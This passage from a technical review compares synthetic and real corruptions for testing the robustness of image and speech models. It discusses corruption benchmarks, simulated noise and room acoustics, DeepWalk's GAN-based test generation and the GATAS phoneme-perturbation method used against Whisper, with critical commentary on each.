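**Real and simulated weather.** In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared more closely matched synthetic and real conditions. They tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian. They ran each network on clear scenes altered with 15 synthetic corruptions at medium strength, and on real scenes photographed at night or in fog, rain or snow. The table shows how well the networks' scores on the synthetic scenes correlated with their scores on the real ones.

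| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the average correlation of 0.759 that testers don't need to photograph bad weather. They correlated raw scores, so part of the correlation probably reflects better networks doing better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. A correlation also describes how networks rank and doesn't show how many errors each will make in real fog.

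The individual rows show that a realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether a transformation tests the right weakness. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation, although it looks different from real snow to a person. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

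*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images that differ from ordinary photographs in gradual steps, found that the ranking of classifiers can change with the strength of the alteration. Rankings also changed with the strength of simple contrast changes. An average over all strengths can therefore rank a model higher even though it performs worse at the strength users meet most often.

Testers can at least tie the strength of a transformation to measurements of real inputs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compares its synthetic rain and snow with photographs of real weather. At each strength, a chosen image statistic has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for the real photographs. *CrowdCC* notes that this checks only selected aspects of appearance and doesn't show that models would rank the same way in real weather.

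Modelling the camera is a more thorough approach. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts abstract transformations with work that follows an image from the scene through the lens and sensor to the camera's software. In a camera, noise arises at the sensor, and the software then smooths, sharpens and compresses it along with the picture. A generator that adds independent noise to the finished file creates grain rarely found in camera images. According to the same paper, though, real-camera studies often lack common severity scales, so their results are hard to compare.

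Realistic corruptions can also be too common in training data to be informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that the huge web collections used for training already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on these may show only that the model was trained on similar pictures. Their six new distortions are designed to be unlike anything on the web. They therefore test how well a model adapts to unfamiliar images better than realistic corruptions do, but they are a worse estimate of its performance in use.

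### Recorded noise, rooms and speakers

For speech, testers can combine real and simulated conditions. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, assembled 114 scenarios for testing recognisers:

| Source of difficulty | Recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | English and Spanish accents | synthetic voices, changes of pitch, speed and tempo |
| Noise | dinner parties and meetings | white noise, or recorded noise mixed into clean speech |
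| Rooms | near and distant microphones at those gatherings | echo and room responses |

Shah and colleagues use both natural and simulated recordings because the two serve different purposes. Natural recordings may show how well a model performs on average in use, but a volunteer's recording can combine a cheap microphone, a noisy room and an unfamiliar accent, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Simulation lets testers change one thing at a time. For the accent test, the researchers kept only recordings whose estimated sound quality was above a threshold, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of noise for an effect of accent.

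Robustness here means how much the word error rate (WER) rises from clean speech to the difficult scenario. For simulated scenarios, the words and speakers stay the same. For the English dinner parties and meetings, the clean reference is audiobook recordings, so the rise reflects casual speech and different vocabulary as well as the microphone and the room.

**Rooms.** DeepCruiser has no operator for reverberation, although almost every indoor recording contains some. Sound reaches a microphone directly and again after bouncing off walls and furniture. A room impulse response h records how a room answers a single click, and the simulation applies that answer to every sample of the speech x:

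$$y(t) = \sum_k h(k)\, x(t-k)$$

If the room had only one reflection, half as strong as the direct sound and 50 milliseconds behind it, y(t) would be x(t) + 0.5x(t − 800) at 16,000 samples a second. A real room adds thousands of reflections, so those of a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it.

Training experiments suggest that synthetic speech is more useful when it resembles real recordings more closely. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), a recogniser trained on real speech had a word error rate (WER) of 8.68% on real test recordings. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech left WER almost unchanged, at 8.74%. When the synthetic speech had simulated room acoustics, WER fell to 8.01%.

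**Noise.** *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) fine-tuned two speech models, one of them Whisper, to turn English speech into Hindi text, using equal amounts of speech with each kind of noise. Gaussian noise prepared the models poorly for real environments. Pink noise, which has more energy at low frequencies, worked better, but not as well as recordings from 12 real environments. Noise from an acoustic simulator was about as good as the recordings. This experiment and the one on rooms measured how useful the sounds were for training, which is only indirect evidence about testing. Still, noise that does little to prepare a model for real environments is probably a poor test of how well the model will work in them.

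Simulated effects that are realistic separately can be unrealistic when combined. *RealClass* (2025) simulated classroom speech for training. Adding room acoustics lowered WER on real classroom recordings by about 2 points, and adding children's chatter lowered it by about 3. Using both was slightly worse than using the chatter alone. The paper attributes this to reverberation the simulator had already added to the chatter, so the speech and noise didn't seem to come from the same room. After further training, WER was 26.2% with the simulated data and 21.1% with real classroom data.

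The CHiME-4 collection allows a more direct comparison between mixed and recorded noisy speech. *Denoising GER* (2025) describes one part as recordings of people speaking on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction, and the other as clean speech mixed with noise recorded in the same four environments. If a recogniser does much worse on the real recordings, the mixed speech probably lacks something important, such as the way people change their voices in noise.

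Synthetic accented speech can be easier to recognize than real accented speech. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports that the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 28.9% on 500 real recordings of Nigerian-accented English and 17.1% on synthetic speech with a Nigerian accent. The two sets used different sentences, so some of the gap may come from the text.

### DeepWalk

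Learned generators are meant to build realism into the transformation itself. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) introduced DeepWalk, which relies on the idea that realistic pictures occupy a manifold, a tiny part of the space of all pixel grids. A short list of coordinates can describe a position on the manifold. In the paper's map of Border Collie photographs, one coordinate is related to which way the dog faces and another to whether it stands or lies down.

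DeepWalk first trains a GAN to turn 120 coordinates and a class label into a picture. To place a seed x on the map, it starts from random coordinates z and adjusts them until the GAN's picture G(z) closely matches the seed:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z L(x, G(z))$$

Here L measures the difference between the two pictures. DeepWalk then moves to new coordinates and uses the GAN to generate a picture from them. It keeps the new position if the picture raises a coverage criterion and is not unusually sensitive to small changes in the coordinates. Unusual sensitivity is a sign that the picture is unrealistic. The moves are random at first, but DeepWalk increasingly favours directions in which earlier moves raised coverage.

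The class label is there to keep a dog from turning into a car. Yuan and colleagues argue that a generator which puts all classes on one continuous map must produce many meaningless pictures in the gaps between them. If K is the number of classes, β the share of them that the generator covers, D the smallest distance between two classes, and L now the limit on how fast the generator's output can change, the share α of valid pictures satisfies

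$$\alpha \le \exp\left(-\frac{D}{2L}\sqrt{2\ln(K\beta)}\right)$$

This supports the paper's title less than it seems to. With a separate map for each class, K is 1, and at full coverage the formula gives only α ≤ 1, which is true of any share. The bound then allows high validity without guaranteeing it. Having many classes also doesn't make validity negligible by itself. If D/2L is 0.1, going from 10 classes to 1,000 lowers the limit only from 81% to 69%.

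Guided by neuron coverage, DeepWalk found 19,679 failures in an ImageNet classifier in six hours, and DeepHunter found 7,455. Without the learned directions, DeepWalk found 7,337, so the larger count came from the learned directions and not from the GAN alone.

Yuan and colleagues measured realism with automatic scores instead of human judges. One was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is related to KID and is also better when lower. DeepWalk scored 54, DeepHunter 70 and DeepTest 120. This is fair evidence that DeepTest's repeated distortions look less natural. However, the comparison favours DeepWalk because its GAN was trained to imitate the same pictures that the score uses as its reference. DeepWalk's pictures also had rather blurry backgrounds.

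Changing a scene's contents can also change the correct answer. In driving scenes, DeepWalk could alter the direction of the road, so the seed's steering angle no longer applied. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared three networks with one another instead of relying on the seed's angle, much as DeepXplore does.

The researchers also applied DeepWalk to one-second recordings of spoken digits, treating each spectrogram as an image. It found 1,449 failures, and retraining on them raised accuracy from 93.96% to 94.52%. The researchers take this gain as proof that the generated recordings were realistic. But such a small gain could have other explanations, and only a listening test could show whether a "five" that the model misclassified still sounded like "five".

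### GATAS

GATAS, the generator that Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested on Whisper in 2026, changes how a synthetic voice pronounces a sentence. Its text-to-speech program first converts the sentence into phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and describes each one by an embedding of 512 numbers. GATAS mixes these embeddings h with random ones:

$$h' = (1-\kappa) \odot h + \kappa \odot h_{noise}$$

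Each phoneme has its own weight κ between 0 and 1, which applies to all 512 numbers in its embedding. If one of the numbers is 2.0, its random counterpart is −1.0 and the weight is 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 1.4. For a sentence of 20 phonemes, the search covers 20 weights instead of 10,240 numbers. The speech program then turns the mixed embeddings into sound, keeping the original timing and voice.

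An evolutionary search chooses the weights to meet two objectives. One is to lower the share of content words that Whisper gets right:

$$F_1 = \frac{|W(GT) \cap W(ASR)|}{|W(GT)|}$$

W(GT) is the set of content words in the original sentence, and W(ASR) is the set in Whisper's transcript. Both sets exclude words such as "the", and word endings are stripped. In one test, Whisper transcribed "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" as "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". Only two of the four content words match, so $F_1$ is 0.5, although the WER is only 20%.

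The other objective is to keep the sound close to the unmodified synthetic speech, as measured by PESQ, a formula that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality. PESQ runs from −0.5 to 4.5, and GATAS minimises

$$F_2 = 1 - \frac{PESQ + 0.5}{5}$$

The search stops early once $F_1$ is at most 0.5 and $F_2$ at most 0.2, which corresponds to a PESQ of 3.5 or more. GATAS changed the transcript for 98 of 100 sentences, counting any change, including those from searches that never reached the two thresholds.

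Ten people then rated 50 clips, ten for each method. They scored technical quality (freedom from noise and distortion) and semantic quality (how coherent and meaningful the speech was) from 1 to 5.

| Speech | Technical quality | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified synthetic speech | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| GATAS | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| Gradient attack (PGD) | 3.73 | 3.98 |
| SMACK (changes rhythm and intonation) | 1.31 | 1.57 |
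| Waveform mixing | 1.24 | 1.33 |

GATAS speech clearly sounded clean, but the comparison used output from the same speech program, in a single voice, so it doesn't show that the clips resemble recordings of people. The mispronunciations also differ from those of a real accent. Speakers with an accent tend to change particular sounds in a consistent way, while GATAS moves each phoneme by a separate amount towards random numbers.

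The waveform baseline uses the same search, but mixes the sound itself with Gaussian noise and still looks for mixtures in which Whisper loses half the content words. Whisper's training data included plenty of noise, so only severe damage causes that many errors. The rating of 1.24 therefore describes speech that the search had nearly destroyed, and does not apply to a recording with mild noise at 20 dB.

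The study also doesn't establish whether people would still hear the original words after the phonemes are altered. In another test, Whisper transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". If the mixing had turned the "p" into something close to a "t", people might have heard "town" too, and Whisper would have been right about that word. PESQ is unlikely to prevent this, because one altered consonant takes up very little of the clip. The semantic ratings don't rule it out either, since a listener can find a sentence clear and coherent while hearing a different word. Checking for this would require listeners to transcribe the clips.

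### Simple and learned generators compared

| | Fixed operations | Recorded noise and room responses | Learned generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | exact: an angle, a gain, a number of semitones | the place and the signal-to-noise ratio | weak: one coordinate can change several things |
| Cost | very low | a collection of recordings | a day of training for DeepWalk on ImageNet; about 5,000 Whisper runs and 3.7 minutes per GATAS test |
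| Realism | varies: good for a darker picture, poor for a new viewpoint or speaker | good for the background, but the speaker doesn't react to it | often natural in appearance or sound, but only as varied as the training data |
| Label safety | testers can measure a limit with people | words stay the same while they remain audible | the object or word itself can change |

Fixed operations are the best way to find out what a model is sensitive to. If accuracy drops at a rotation of 12 degrees, the developer knows what to investigate. A failure from DeepWalk is harder to trace because it may involve a new pose, a new background and a blur at once. For background noise and room acoustics, mixing in recordings gives most of the realism of a learned generator with little effort and less risk that the transcript no longer matches the audio. Learned generators are worth using when the tester needs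 a change that no formula describes, such as a different pose, and has people to check the failures. That check is essential because many image generators have low label-preservation rates.

A generated test set that sounds natural can't necessarily replace real recordings. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) compared synthetic and real test sets for Turkish speech recognisers. The synthetic speech was good enough for coarse comparisons, but not for separating recognisers of similar quality, measuring absolute accuracy or locating failures. The paper expresses a synthetic set's worth as an equivalent number of real recordings, which was only about 10 on one collection and 8 on another. Cloning voices from a small real sample, and using that sample to decide whether to add the sound of the real recording channel, raised the number to between 70 and 122 on the first collection and 54 on the second.
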